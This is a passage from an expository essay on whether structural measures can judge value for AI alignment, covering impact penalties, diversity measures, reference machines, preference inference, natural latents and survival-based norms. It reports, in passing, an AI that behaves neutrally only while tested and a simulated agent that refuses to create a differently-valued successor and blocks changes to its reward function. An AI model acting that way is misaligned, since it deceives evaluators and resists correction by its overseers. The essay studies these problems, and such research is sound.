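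Krakovna didn't think this ruined the project. Designers could use human preferences to choose which features of the world the measure covers, or to give some options more weight than others. In 2018, she and her colleagues had suggested that an AI could learn such weights from human feedback. One objection is that an AI that has to learn some preferences might as well learn all of them. Krakovna was uncertain about this, but thought people might find a separate penalty easier to inspect than a single learned reward that mixed the task with everything to avoid. She called the approach "minimalistic value alignment", because a rough idea of what people don't want may be easier to capture than a full account of what they do.

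### Checking whether an optimiser plays favourites

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, doubted that impact measures would work as a safeguard. In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, a forum post responding to Turner's, he notes that designers normally add the impact penalty to the AI's training objective. This penalty does little if the AI pursues something other than that objective. If the problem is instead that the objective is wrong, the penalty would have to capture nearly everything people care about, and it is unclear what the penalty would then add.

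Hubinger proposed using the mathematics to check whether an AI's method of optimising is *value-neutral*, meaning that it serves different goals about equally well. He worried about AIs that try to do what people ask but are much better at promoting some values than others. Values that are easy to specify could then crowd out the rest.

Suppose two people use copies of the same optimiser, one to get more clicks on a website and the other to help friendships last. If we can measure the gains in comparable units, the optimiser might add 8 units for clicks and 2 for friendships. The average gain is 5, and the standard deviation, which measures how far the gains spread around the average, is 3. An optimiser that added 5 units for each would have the same average but a standard deviation of zero, so it would count as neutral. AUP averages the sizes of the changes, so it can't distinguish these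 two optimisers.

This is a good use for a structural measure because the result doesn't have to show which goal is better, though the measure still needs a list of goals and a common unit for them. Hubinger hoped that later work could remove the need to list every value people care about. One commenter pointed out that some goals are impossible for anyone to advance, so even a fair optimiser would look biased if the list included building perpetual motion machines as well as making paperclips. Another warned that a deceptive AI might behave neutrally only during the test. Hubinger answered that the test should examine the procedure the AI runs internally rather than its outputs, but he accepted that some trickery would still be possible without a further guarantee about how the AI plans.

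### Side-effect penalties for language models

Language models can now send emails, edit files and run programs, so they can cause side effects in many more ways than an agent in a grid world can. The preprint *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the AUP penalty to such agents. Its method replaces the auxiliary goals with *overseers*, which can be any programs that score each possible action. The penalty is the sum of the differences between each overseer's score for an action and its score for a cautious baseline action. The agent picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty.

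AUP's designers had to guess λ, while Overman and Bayati adjust it as the agent works. Suppose the target is violations in at most 10% of steps, and the step size is 0.1. After a violation, λ rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09. After a clean step, it falls by 0.01. Nine clean steps cancel one violation, which keeps the long-run rate at about one in ten. Overman and Bayati prove that the rate converges to the target or below if the baseline action is always safe, the overseers can distinguish every other action from it, and the agent learns after each step whether it did something wrong.

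They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games that people have annotated for ethical violations such as deception and theft. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the usefulness of each action, and five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers. Without the penalty, the agent in one game committed violations in 21.5% of steps and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a target of 15%, violations fell to 12.7% and the reward was about the same at 55.5. With a target of 5%, violations fell to 6.2%, but the reward dropped to 39.5. The method also kept violations close to its targets in a coding test.

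So the AUP formula can help restrain a language model, but this use of it is no longer value-agnostic. Overman and Bayati assigned each overseer an ethical concern (harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness or trust). The games had no option to do nothing, so the baseline was whichever action involved the fewest violations. Human ethical categories therefore determined both what the overseers looked for and what counted as cautious. Overman and Bayati also say their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run rate. An AI that caused one disaster in a million steps would stay well within a 5% target.

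Other recent work measures side effects without penalising them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 201 tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets, each with a trap that might lead an agent to do something its user hasn't authorised. The benchmark flagged 15.2% of 2,211 runs across 11 models. The rate was 38.8% on tasks with ambiguous instructions and averaged 8.4% on the others. Models that completed similar numbers of tasks differed by a factor of 4.7 in how often they were flagged.

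The benchmark's standard for side effects is what the user authorised, which a purely structural measure could easily miss. If an assistant emails a salary list to the wrong Anna, it sends one message, just as it would to the right one. Its ability to pursue random goals may be almost the same either way, and the difference is whether the list went to the Anna the user meant.

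## Does every structural measure hide a choice about what counts?

A measure that recorded who had read the salary list, and not just how many messages the assistant sent, could tell the right Anna from the wrong one. This suggests a general argument against judging value from structure alone:

1. An AI can compute a structural measure only from a description of the world. The description settles which variables to include, how finely to divide them, what period to cover and how much weight each part gets.
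2. Different descriptions of the same outcomes can rank them differently.
3. The structure of the world doesn't determine which description to use.
4. So whoever supplies the description helps to decide which outcomes the measure favours.

The second premise has already come up in the grouping of states in causal measures, the red and blue cars, and the observer's memory in open-endedness. It also holds for the lake. Plan B's eight strains of bacteria scored 3 bits, and Plan A's trout, perch, pondweed and water fleas scored 2. Suppose the forecast sorts organisms into fish, plants, crustaceans and bacteria. Plan A is then half fish, a quarter plants and a quarter crustaceans, which gives 1.5 bits. Plan B is all bacteria and scores 0, so the AI switches to Plan A. The score also depends on how organisms are weighted. If the AI keeps the original categories but counts by mass, and trout make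 up 97% of Plan A's total with 1% for each of the others, Plan A's score falls from 2 bits to about 0.24.

Some choices, such as the units used for entropy, never change a ranking. Some comparisons also come out the same under any grouping. If one lake contains every kind of organism found in another, plus one more, it will have at least as many groups however the kinds are grouped. But the extra kind could be a poisonous bacterium, so a ranking that holds under every grouping can still put the worse lake first.

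Most of the disagreement is about the third premise.

### The ugly duckling

An AI might try to avoid choosing a grouping by measuring how alike the kinds are overall and giving less credit to similar ones. Ryo's diversity measure relied on the judgement that cats are more like dogs than like chairs. In 1969, Satosi Watanabe proved a theorem that casts doubt on whether logic alone could supply such judgements. He called it the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it seems to imply that a duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other.

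Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, discusses a short version by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, which treats every possible class of things as a property that its members share. Take a trout, a perch and a bacterium. Each is either in a given class or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible classes:

- the empty class
- {trout}, {perch} and {bacterium}
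- {trout, perch}, {trout, bacterium} and {perch, bacterium}
- {trout, perch, bacterium}

Any two of the three organisms share exactly two classes, the class containing only those two and the class of all three. The trout and the perch share {trout, perch} and the class of all three, and for the trout and the bacterium the first class is {trout, bacterium} instead.

Counting differences doesn't help, because exactly four classes separate each pair, meaning they contain one member but not the other. If we define resemblance as the number of shared classes divided by the number of shared and separating classes, every pair scores 2/6, or a third. With n things, each pair shares 2^(n−2) classes and twice as many separate it, so the score is still a third.

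If a diversity measure gave every feature equal weight, every pair of kinds would therefore be equally different. Measuring diversity would then amount to counting kinds, and the AI would again choose the eight strains of bacteria. In a passage that Blumson quotes, James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny, who write about biodiversity, similarly think it hopeless to classify organisms by overall similarity, because if every characteristic counts, a horse fly, a fruit fly and a bee are all equally similar.

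Giving some classes more weight than others restores the differences. Suppose {trout, perch}, the class of fish, counts ten times as much as any other class. The trout and the perch then share 11 out of 15 units of weight and score 0.73, while each scores 0.13 with the bacterium. But someone who wants to protect native wildlife might give the extra weight to {perch, bacterium}, because people brought both of them to the lake, and the perch would then score higher with the bacterium than with the trout.

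Blumson argues that many theories that admit fewer properties have the same problem, so it may not help to object that most of these classes, such as {trout, bacterium}, are only lists and not real properties. The philosopher David Armstrong, for example, rejected negative properties such as "not a fish" and either-or properties such as "a trout or a bacterium". Blumson argues that Armstrong's theory leaves each thing with at most one property, so that no two different things resemble each other at all. Blumson prefers to keep the properties and weight them by their "naturalness or importance". Naturalness might be a fact about the world that an AI could discover, but a property's importance usually depends on whom it matters to.

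In *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), Watanabe proved a general theorem that covers both the duckling and another of Goodman's puzzles. In a simple version of that puzzle, a thing is "grue" if it is green before 2030 or blue from then on, and "bleen" if it is blue before 2030 or green from then on. A pond that stays green changes from grue to bleen when 2030 begins, while a pond that turns from green to blue at that moment stays grue. An AI that counted changes of colour would rank the two ponds in opposite orders depending on which words it used. Which words seem simpler also depends on which ones we start with, because someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", just as we need one to define "grue".

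### Simple in which language?

Kolmogorov complexity has the same problem, because the length of the shortest program that produces a string depends on the programming language. In the theory, choosing a language means choosing a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program.

The *invariance theorem* limits how much the choice of reference machine matters. For any two machines U and V, there is a number c such that |K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x, where K_U(x) and K_V(x) are the complexities of x on U and V. This is because U can run any of V's programs by putting a translator in front of it, and the translator adds the same number of bits to every program.

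Suppose c is 2,000 bits. Two books with complexities of 900,000 and 1,000,000 bits on one machine will keep their order on the other, but two notes with complexities of 900 and 1,000 bits might swap. The theorem also doesn't limit how large c can be, since it's always possible to design a machine that makes it larger.

For prediction, this guarantee is often good enough. An ideal predictor that favours simple explanations makes only a limited number of mistakes on any sequence that a program can generate, and a bad choice of machine raises that limit by a fixed amount.

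Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that agents have no such protection. They study AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every environment that a program could simulate, gives simpler ones a higher probability, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. For any fixed policy, such as doing nothing, they can design a reference machine that makes AIXI follow it.

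The machine gives a high probability to a world with a trap. This world behaves normally while the agent does nothing, but never rewards it again once it does anything else. An agent that does nothing never gets evidence against the trap, because the world would look the same without the trap. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the trap has probability 10/11. If the agent expects a reward of 0.2 from doing nothing, it will keep doing nothing, because its expected reward from acting is at most 1/11, or about 0.09. A predictor doesn't get stuck like this, because it sees the right answer after every guess.

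The choice of machine also affects what counts as a good agent. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring intelligence as the average reward an agent would earn across all these environments, with more weight on simple ones. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI scores close to zero on some machines and that doing nothing scores close to the maximum on others.

A standard called *Pareto optimality* avoids the arbitrary choice of machine that the intelligence score depends on. An agent meets the standard if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But every agent meets it, because whenever a rival behaves differently, some environment gives the first agent more reward than the rival.

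Leike and Hutter call their machines unnatural, and nobody is likely to build an AI around one by accident, but they found no satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller looked for one in 2010 by considering how easily machines simulate one another, and proved that his method gives no answer. Another idea is to require short translators to and from a standard machine, but somebody must still choose the standard. This requirement also may not exclude much, since the trap machine in the example needs at most 4 extra bits to run any of the standard machine's programs. An agent could also escape a bad starting point by exploring more, but Leike and Hutter warn that the known method makes it take actions despite evidence that they are probably very damaging or dangerous.

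### Values and mistakes

The structure of the world doesn't settle what is good. An AI that tried instead to infer what people value from the structure of their behaviour would also need something that isn't in the data, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

Suppose a woman loses to her daughter at chess every Sunday. She may want to win but play badly, or she may be losing on purpose because she wants her daughter to win. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into actions and includes her biases. Together they produce her policy, π = p(R), which specifies what she would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows π perfectly. Even then, for any R there is some p that gives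 the right π, so further observation can't rule out any set of values.

Scientists often choose among explanations that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Here, this favours some absurd ones:

- The woman wants nothing, and her planner produces these actions regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and she is perfectly rational.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does at each moment, and she always chooses the worst option.

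Each of these absurd explanations needs only a record of her behaviour and a few lines of code. A realistic explanation must also include how much tiredness, overconfidence and affection for her daughter affect her play. Suppose the record takes 1,000,000 bits and the code takes 100, so an absurd explanation takes 1,000,100 bits, while the realistic one takes 1,005,000. An AI that halved an explanation's probability for each extra bit would consider the absurd explanation 2^4,900 times as probable as the realistic one.

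Armstrong and Mindermann give informal arguments, but no proof, that realistic explanations are longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. To work out what those people valued, we have to decide how much of each price was a mistake, and people from different cultures disagree about which behaviour is irrational.

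They also show that she might equally want the opposite and always act against it, and this result doesn't depend on that claim. This explanation is almost exactly as long as the realistic one because it only puts a minus sign in front of both p and R. That assumes a reasonable programming language. In an odd enough language, the true explanation could be the shortest of all, but this brings back the question of which reference machine to use.

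A defender could suggest that the AI look beyond her behaviour to her brain, where aiming to win and aiming to lose might look different. That might well settle the chess case. But somebody would still have to decide which brain activity counts as wanting something, and in cases such as addiction people disagree about whether a craving is part of what a person values.

Armstrong and Mindermann regard their result as a case of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Yet people routinely work out what others want, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and hope that an AI given a few of them could learn the rest from data.

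### Specifying a process instead

If people have to supply assumptions, they might prefer to say as little as possible about outcomes and instead specify a process from which good values would develop. Spizzirri defends this approach in *Exploring Syntropic Frameworks in AI Alignment*, a preprint from December 2025. The paper's criterion is *syntropy*, which Spizzirri defines as the repeated reduction of uncertainty between agents as they model each other and align their internal states.

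The measure is roughly H(A₂|M₁), the uncertainty that remains about what the second agent will do once we know the first agent's model of it. Syntropy is the fall in this uncertainty over time. Suppose a household robot starts with no idea which of eight rooms a woman will enter next, so its uncertainty is 3 bits. After a month with her, it has narrowed the options to two equally likely rooms, and its uncertainty has fallen by 2 bits. If she has also learned to predict the robot, they can stay out of each other's way and cooperate more easily.

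The robot could remove the third bit by locking her in the kitchen. A fraudster who studies his victims also reduces his uncertainty about them. Spizzirri calls this second danger "manipulative syntropy" and says training would need constraints and oversight to discourage it. Those constraints would have to distinguish cooperation from exploitation, since both can lower prediction error.

Spizzirri concedes that designers must still specify the AI's architecture, its objectives, what its environment allows, and what counts as a gain in syntropy. In the robot's case, they would have to choose whether to measure uncertainty about the woman's movements, her words or her feelings. Spizzirri claims that these choices are easier to test than a complete list of values, and that mistakes in them may be easier to manage.

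He plans to test this in the video game Minecraft, with agents that start without language and learn from teachers. There are no results yet. The designers would already be making choices about what counts before the agents learn anything, because they would build in hunger, pain, curiosity and loneliness. If the agents came to value company, it would be partly because the designers included loneliness.

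### Concepts that many learners share

The best reply to the general argument is that its third premise is false, because facts about the world make some descriptions better than others. Temperature describes a gas far better than the energy of seventeen molecules picked at random. The search for a natural abstraction of Good relied on a more general idea, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, that different learners in the same world will arrive at similar concepts. If the hypothesis is true, an AI wouldn't need people to tell it which classes to weight.

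Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a version of this. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once she knows the variable, neither part tells her anything further about the other.
- *Redundancy*: she can work out the variable from either part alone.

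Temperature approximately meets both conditions for two separate regions of a gas at equilibrium. Thermometers in the two regions give nearly the same reading, and once Alice knows the temperature, she can learn almost nothing about the positions of molecules in one region from those in the other.

If Alice's variable is a natural latent, she can be sure that Bob's concepts determine it, provided that his variable also accounts for everything that connects the two parts. The idea behind the proof is that both parts reveal the temperature, so it is information they share. Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it must determine the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee.

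If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The second batch leaves on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer from the first. The theorem implies that anyone who knows the coin's bias can work out Carol's answer with no more than about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

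This is a real answer to Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, which treats all classes alike. Mediation and redundancy pick out a few variables without relying on anyone's wishes. But the guarantee is limited, because natural latents don't always exist and the agents have to agree beforehand on how to divide what they observe. If we divide the lake into northern and southern halves, the variable they share may be the chemistry of the water, but if we divide it into this year and next year, it may be which species have settled there.

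### Do AI models converge?

Researchers have looked for such convergence in trained AI systems. A model turns each picture or sentence into a list of numbers, called its representation. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that different models' representations become more alike as the models become more capable, even when one learns from pictures and another from text. To test it, researchers take captioned pictures and find each picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model. They then count how many of those neighbours' captions are also among the ten nearest to the original picture's caption in a language model. With 1,001 pictures, chance would give an overlap of 1%.

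*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but notes that different similarity measures give inconsistent results. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that models whose representations are longer lists of numbers score higher on some measures even when the representations are unrelated. They also found that models with more layers score higher, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 24 layers each allow 576 comparisons, and two with 80 layers each allow 6,400.

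To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs to find what score chance would produce. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The models still matched in which items they placed near each other, but not in how far apart they placed them.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in an October preprint, *From Plato to Aristotle*, that the correction itself may have removed some of the convergence. In one family of language models, similarity increased with model size before the correction (a trend of 0.68) but decreased with size after it (−0.85). When they instead compared fixed layers, in the middle of the models or at the end, similarity still increased with size. They conclude that the question of overall convergence is still open.

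Shi and colleagues also explain that these studies disagree because each uses a different standard for agreement between models. Suppose three pictures lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 from a fourth in one model, and at 1, 4 and 9 in another. The models match if researchers compare the order of the neighbours, but not if they compare the distances. So even whether two models share a description depends on how researchers choose to describe them.

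Other evidence suggests that some of the similarity between models has little to do with the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On a common similarity score, models with random parameters scored 0.864, while trained models scored 0.612. Untrained models have learned nothing, so their similarity must come from their shared design. Among trained models, similarity was highest early in the processing of a problem and on problems the models failed to solve.

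Whether AI concepts resemble human ones matters more for judging value. In one test, people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. By Watanabe's theorem, there is no odd one out until some features count for more than others, so people must weight features to answer. The THINGS database holds 4.7 million of these judgements from 12,340 participants. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) reports that models matched the human choice 43.74% of the time, and 49.94% after additional training on recordings of brain activity. Guessing would match about 33% of the time, and people don't always agree with one another either. The models evidently share some human weightings without this training, but not all.

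### Choosing what to predict

If further research showed that all capable learners describe the world in much the same way, the third premise would be false for at least one purpose, prediction. That would not settle whether a description that is good for prediction is also the right one for judging outcomes.

*Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021) argues that how good an abstraction is depends on the questions someone asks of it. For example, an AI that forecasts how many beds a hospital will need next week might do well with patients' ages, diagnoses and the time of year. Whether they are in pain tonight may add very little to the forecast, so the AI can reasonably leave it out without implying that pain is unimportant. *The Foundations of Cognitive Relativity* (1991) takes the stronger view that concepts can't be separated from evaluation guided by the values of the occasion,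 but choosing variables for prediction needn't involve a choice of values, such as a view about how patients should live.

This changes if the hospital uses the same description to score its plans. A plan that saved money on painkillers would lose no points for the extra suffering, even though nobody decided that pain doesn't matter.

A defender can answer, probably rightly, that the bed forecast is too narrow and that an AI which had to predict everything would soon need the concept of pain, since pain affects so much of what people do. But the AI would weight each feature by how much it helps with prediction, and by that standard the weather might count for more than pain. Pain and pleasure could also be equally useful for predicting behaviour, which would give the AI no reason to prefer one to the other.

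*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar representations in different AI models don't establish that the models have found a single underlying reality, because they may share accidental correlations. It recommends asking what a representation does in a particular task. If that is right, anyone presenting evidence that models converge should state the task, and the task of judging outcomes already includes a view of what makes them good.

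Natural abstractions could still make it much easier to tell an AI about values. People would still have to ask an AI to prevent pain, but they wouldn't have to define pain in terms of neurons if most learners form the concept.

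## Can a system set its own standard of value?

An AI that has the concept of pain must either be told that pain is bad or arrive at a standard of value by itself. Whether it can arrive at one by itself depends on which ability we mean, because applying a standard, changing it, and having grounds to call the change an improvement are different abilities.

Some systems described as self-directed only apply a standard of value that their designers set. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) aims to build a "self-driven agent" for the home. Its designers list seven kinds of value, such as security and enrichment (the satisfaction of routines like cleaning up after a meal), and give each a fixed weight, which the agent does not evaluate. Suppose tidying the kitchen adds 2 units of enrichment and checking the locks adds 2 units of security. With weights of 0.6 for enrichment and 0.2 for security,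 tidying scores 1.2 and checking the locks scores 0.4, so the agent tidies. If the weights were swapped, it would check the locks.

### Changing a standard

In 2010, Jennings, a researcher on creativity in computers, proposed three conditions for *creative autonomy*:

- The system can judge a work without consulting anyone else.
- It starts and guides changes to its own standards, without anyone telling it when or how.
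- Its judgements and changes are not purely random.

The last condition excludes a program that picks its tastes at random. The system may still learn from critics at other times. Jennings thought that isolating a program from other people would not make it more autonomous, since its programmer would have fixed the probability of every outcome before it started.

Jennings also sketched how a program might develop its own standards. Suppose it writes tunes and at first judges them only by what its favourite critics would think. One critic, its teacher, praises a tune, and the program scores that tune at 0.9 out of 1. Later the teacher attacks a very similar tune. The program updates its model of the teacher, which now gives the first tune only 0.4. But the program must also keep enough confidence in its past work, so it adds a rule of its own that keeps the score at 0.8.

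A program like this could meet all three conditions, but it changed its standard to protect its pride, and that gives us no reason to think the new standard is better than the teacher's. Jennings didn't claim that it would be, and conceded that the changes would be more accidental than deliberate. Jennings meant the conditions to help show that software can be more than an extension of its programmer's creativity.

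Kahl's unreviewed 2026 preprint adds a requirement about evidence. By its definition, a system has *epistemic generativity* if it can revise the function it uses to evaluate its options, and its revisions come from within and respond to evidence. Current AI systems use such a function to choose what to do but can't revise it. A program that composed a million original tunes to satisfy a fixed scoring rule would not qualify. Nor would the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code but doesn't choose the benchmarks it has to do well on.

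It is hard to say what would count as evidence against ℒ. If a program that learned from folk songs writes bad jazz, its low scores are evidence that it composes jazz badly. Kahl points out that such failures don't count against the standard itself unless the system can revise it. In a related preprint, Kahl concludes that responsibility for what an AI does stays with the people who define and control its standard.

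Sims, in *Theory as Architecture*, finds a similar gap in AI art. The systems decide what to make and how to make it, but none can fully revise its basic artistic commitments in response to its own work. The Painting Fool comes closest because it generates new scoring functions for itself. It can discover that pencil drawings tend to look bleak, but it can't explain why that matters in a picture. An older program, AARON, followed about 300 rules that the artist Harold Cohen wrote over several decades. Cohen eventually found that a simple method of choosing colours worked as well as the rules he had built up over twenty years. AARON could not have discovered this because, unlike Cohen, it had no sense of good colour that was independent of the rules.

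### The regress of standards

Suppose the tune program now has two standards to choose from. Standard A gives surprise a weight of 0.7 and ease of singing 0.3, and standard B reverses the weights. A program using A writes a tune with 9 points for surprise and 3 for ease of singing, and a program using B writes one with 3 and 9. By standard A, the first tune scores 7.2 and the second 4.8. By standard B, the scores are reversed, so each program has grounds to keep its standard.

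This is an instance of a general problem:

1. To have grounds for calling a new standard better than an old one, a system must compare them by some standard.
2. If it uses the old one or the new one, it assumes what it was trying to show.
3. If it uses another standard, it needs grounds for using that one too.

So the justification goes on forever, runs in a circle, or stops at something the system accepts without further grounds. Ancient sceptics raised the same difficulty about beliefs, and people face it whenever they reconsider their values. Still, anyone who defends machines that set their own standards has to say where the justification stops.

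**A fixed higher standard.** The tune program could choose between A and B by how many people listen to the end. Engineers routinely do this, and it works well, but the program then has no grounds to revise the higher standard and may even have a reason to protect it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) simulates an agent that plans by its current reward function and gets the most reward for making petrol cars. The agent can create a successor with a different reward function. If the successor would value electric cars slightly more but still prefer petrol ones, the agent is indifferent to the change. If the successor might build electric cars instead, the agent avoids creating it, because that would earn less under the current reward function. The agent also has an incentive to block any physical process that could corrupt its reward function.

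**Coherence among existing standards.** A woman may believe that animals which suffer equally deserve equal protection, that she must protect dogs, and that she needn't protect pigs. If she learns that pigs suffer as much as dogs, she has reason to change at least one of these beliefs. People often improve their moral views this way, and the philosopher John Rawls made a version of the method, which he called *reflective equilibrium*, central to ethics. But she could restore consistency by giving up any of the three beliefs, including her concern for dogs. An AI that valued only paperclips would have no conflicting values to reconcile.

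Sims wants an art system's standards to come from one theory of what makes art valuable, and contrasts this with Botto, an AI artist that rates its pictures on a mixture of criteria including composition, audience appeal and potential as a meme. But Sims also welcomes systems built on different theories, and coherence is no basis for choosing among those. More coherence isn't always better, either. Heylighen argues that inconsistent values keep one another in check, as when someone eats freely while hungry and remembers her diet afterwards. A person whose values all served one aim would lack that protection.

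A community of people also votes on Botto's pictures, and the votes train a model that selects the next candidates. Outsiders can notice faults that a system would never find by its own standard. But if the vote decides which pictures are good, Botto's final standard is what the voters like, and it has this standard because its designers decided to hold votes.

Jennings suggested that the ultimate standard could emerge from a society of creators and critics. A single critic could keep prodding the system until it had the tastes the critic wanted. With many critics, no individual could steer it, and styles would form and shift in ways that nobody chose. That may be enough for autonomy, but a society's standards can get worse as well as better. If every member is an AI that adjusts to the others, their agreement gives little reason to think they are right.

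### Norms that come from staying alive

The most promising standard is the system's own survival, because nobody seems to have chosen it. A bacterium that swims away from its food starves, regardless of which way anyone thinks it should swim.

The *organisational account* of norms in biology, whose main defenders include Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, develops this idea. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Pumping helps keep the animal alive, and the living animal in turn maintains the heart. The thumping contributes nothing to this circle. On this account, pumping is therefore the heart's function, even though no designer assigned it, and a heart is failing if it stops pumping but not if it merely goes silent.

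The organisational account also doesn't require an evolutionary history. A rival theory holds that a small black spot means "fly" to a frog because snapping at such spots helped the frog's ancestors survive. That theory implies that a synthetic cell assembled this morning would have no norms, even if it had to find food to last until evening. The cell could have norms immediately on the organisational account.

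Heylighen uses a similar idea to explain where values come from. Living things constantly produce and repair their own parts, and they are *precarious*, meaning that they die if this process stops. Things are therefore good or bad for them depending on whether they help or threaten the process. An animal can't learn which actions are fatal by dying, so evolution supplied internal signals that warn it earlier. For example, bitterness makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. These signals can be wrong, since some sweet fruit is poisonous, but selection removes animals that make such mistakes systematically. The regress appears to end here, because animals with a bad enough standard die out and their standard disappears with them.

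By this criterion, current AI has *acquired preferences* but no values of its own. It can reproduce human judgements, but it doesn't make its own parts, and Heylighen says that if the electricity failed it would stop without trying to restore the supply. An engineer could train an AI agent to look after its own power supply, but Heylighen could answer that the goal would have come from the engineer. He also thinks that a robot body would not be enough, because a robot made of hard, inert parts is far less vulnerable than something that must keep rebuilding itself. *Re-biologizing RL* (2025) likewise argues that evolution alone can't explain what makes something an agent, and that a theory of agency has to begin with the thermodynamics of the origin of life.

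### Measuring what matters to a system

Survival can also tell us which facts matter to a system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a way to measure this:

1. Choose a system, its environment and a period of time.
2. Work out the system's *viability*, or degree of continued existence, at the end of the period.
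3. Scramble what the system knows, so that its state no longer matches its surroundings, and work out its viability again.
4. The fall in viability is the value of the information.

If we move rocks to different fields, about as many will crumble within a year as if we had left them in place, so information about their surroundings is worth almost nothing to them. Moving a hurricane to another stretch of warm ocean also barely changes how long it lasts. But a bird that has hidden food for the winter is much more likely to die if we move it to an unfamiliar forest. Information can even have negative value. A mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it would do better without this information.

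Kolchinsky and Wolpert define viability as negative entropy, since a living thing can occupy only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its matter. Suppose a bird remembers which of two equally likely trees hides its food. If it eats, it ends up in one of 4 equally likely living states, an entropy of 2 bits. If it starves, it ends up in one of 1,024 equally likely dead states, an entropy of 10 bits. With its memory intact, it always eats, so its viability is −2 bits. With its memory scrambled, it eats half the time, so the entropy is 1 + ½ × 2 + ½ × 10 = 7 bits and its viability is −7 bits. The memory is worth the difference, 5 bits of viability.

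Now suppose the bird also has 1,000 bits of information about pebbles that make no difference to its survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble different parts of the bird's information and look for the smallest amount that must be left intact to keep its viability unchanged. By this measure, only one of the bird's 1,001 bits, the one about the tree, is meaningful to it. Empowerment, by contrast, would count ten useless switches in full.

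But the person who analyses the system still chooses what viability means. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge this, and note that negative entropy doesn't distinguish a human from a rhinoceros, so a man who turned into a rhinoceros could keep his viability by that measure. One could instead use the probability that the system stays in a state where it can maintain itself, but then somebody has to identify those states. By one estimate, only about one in 2^46,000,000 arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium would be alive.

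They reply that viability differs from an ordinary goal because it applies to any physical system, and because almost any goal requires its owner to continue existing. They also hope that someone could derive viability, and the boundary between system and environment, from the dynamics alone. This is a reasonable defence of survival as a common condition for having goals, but it doesn't show that all other goals serve survival. A soldier who dies to save her friends needed to be alive to do it, but staying alive was not her aim.

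If designers write survival into an AI, it is also unclear whether the standard is the AI's own. *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) shows that keeping an agent alive can be turned into ordinary reinforcement learning with a particular reward function. An agent trained this way would be applying a standard it was given, like the household agent with its seven weights. *Re-biologizing RL* suggests that a defender might respond that the designers would have to build something that really falls apart unless it acts, not just something that loses points.

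### Ringstrom's empowerment gain

Empowerment began as an attempt to connect survival with choice. According to *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019), the measure was developed to answer whether some local quantity could guide an organism to survive. Ringstrom (2022), in *Reward is not Necessary*, builds on this with an agent that has internal needs but no reward signal. If the agent neglects its needs, it enters a state it can never leave, which represents death. It chooses plans by how much they would increase its empowerment.

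Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, present empowerment gain as a theory of value. They imagine a honey badger that has to stay hydrated while it takes honey and flowers to a friend. A locked door blocks a mountain pass, and a key will open it. An ordinary designer might give the badger 10 points for picking up the key, but the badger would have no way to understand why the key was worth 10. Ringstrom and Schrater define the key's value as

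V(key) = E(with the key) − E(without it),

where E is empowerment and everything else stays the same. Suppose the badger can complete only one task without the key and any of four tasks with it. Its empowerment rises from log₂ 1 = 0 bits to log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the key is worth 2 bits to it.

In their formulation, the badger chooses among whole tasks as well as single steps. The key had value only near the door when they calculated empowerment three single steps ahead, but it had value everywhere on the map when they calculated empowerment over tasks. The badger's values can also change as it learns. If it discovers that the key opens a shed full of tools, the key becomes worth more, although nobody has changed any reward.

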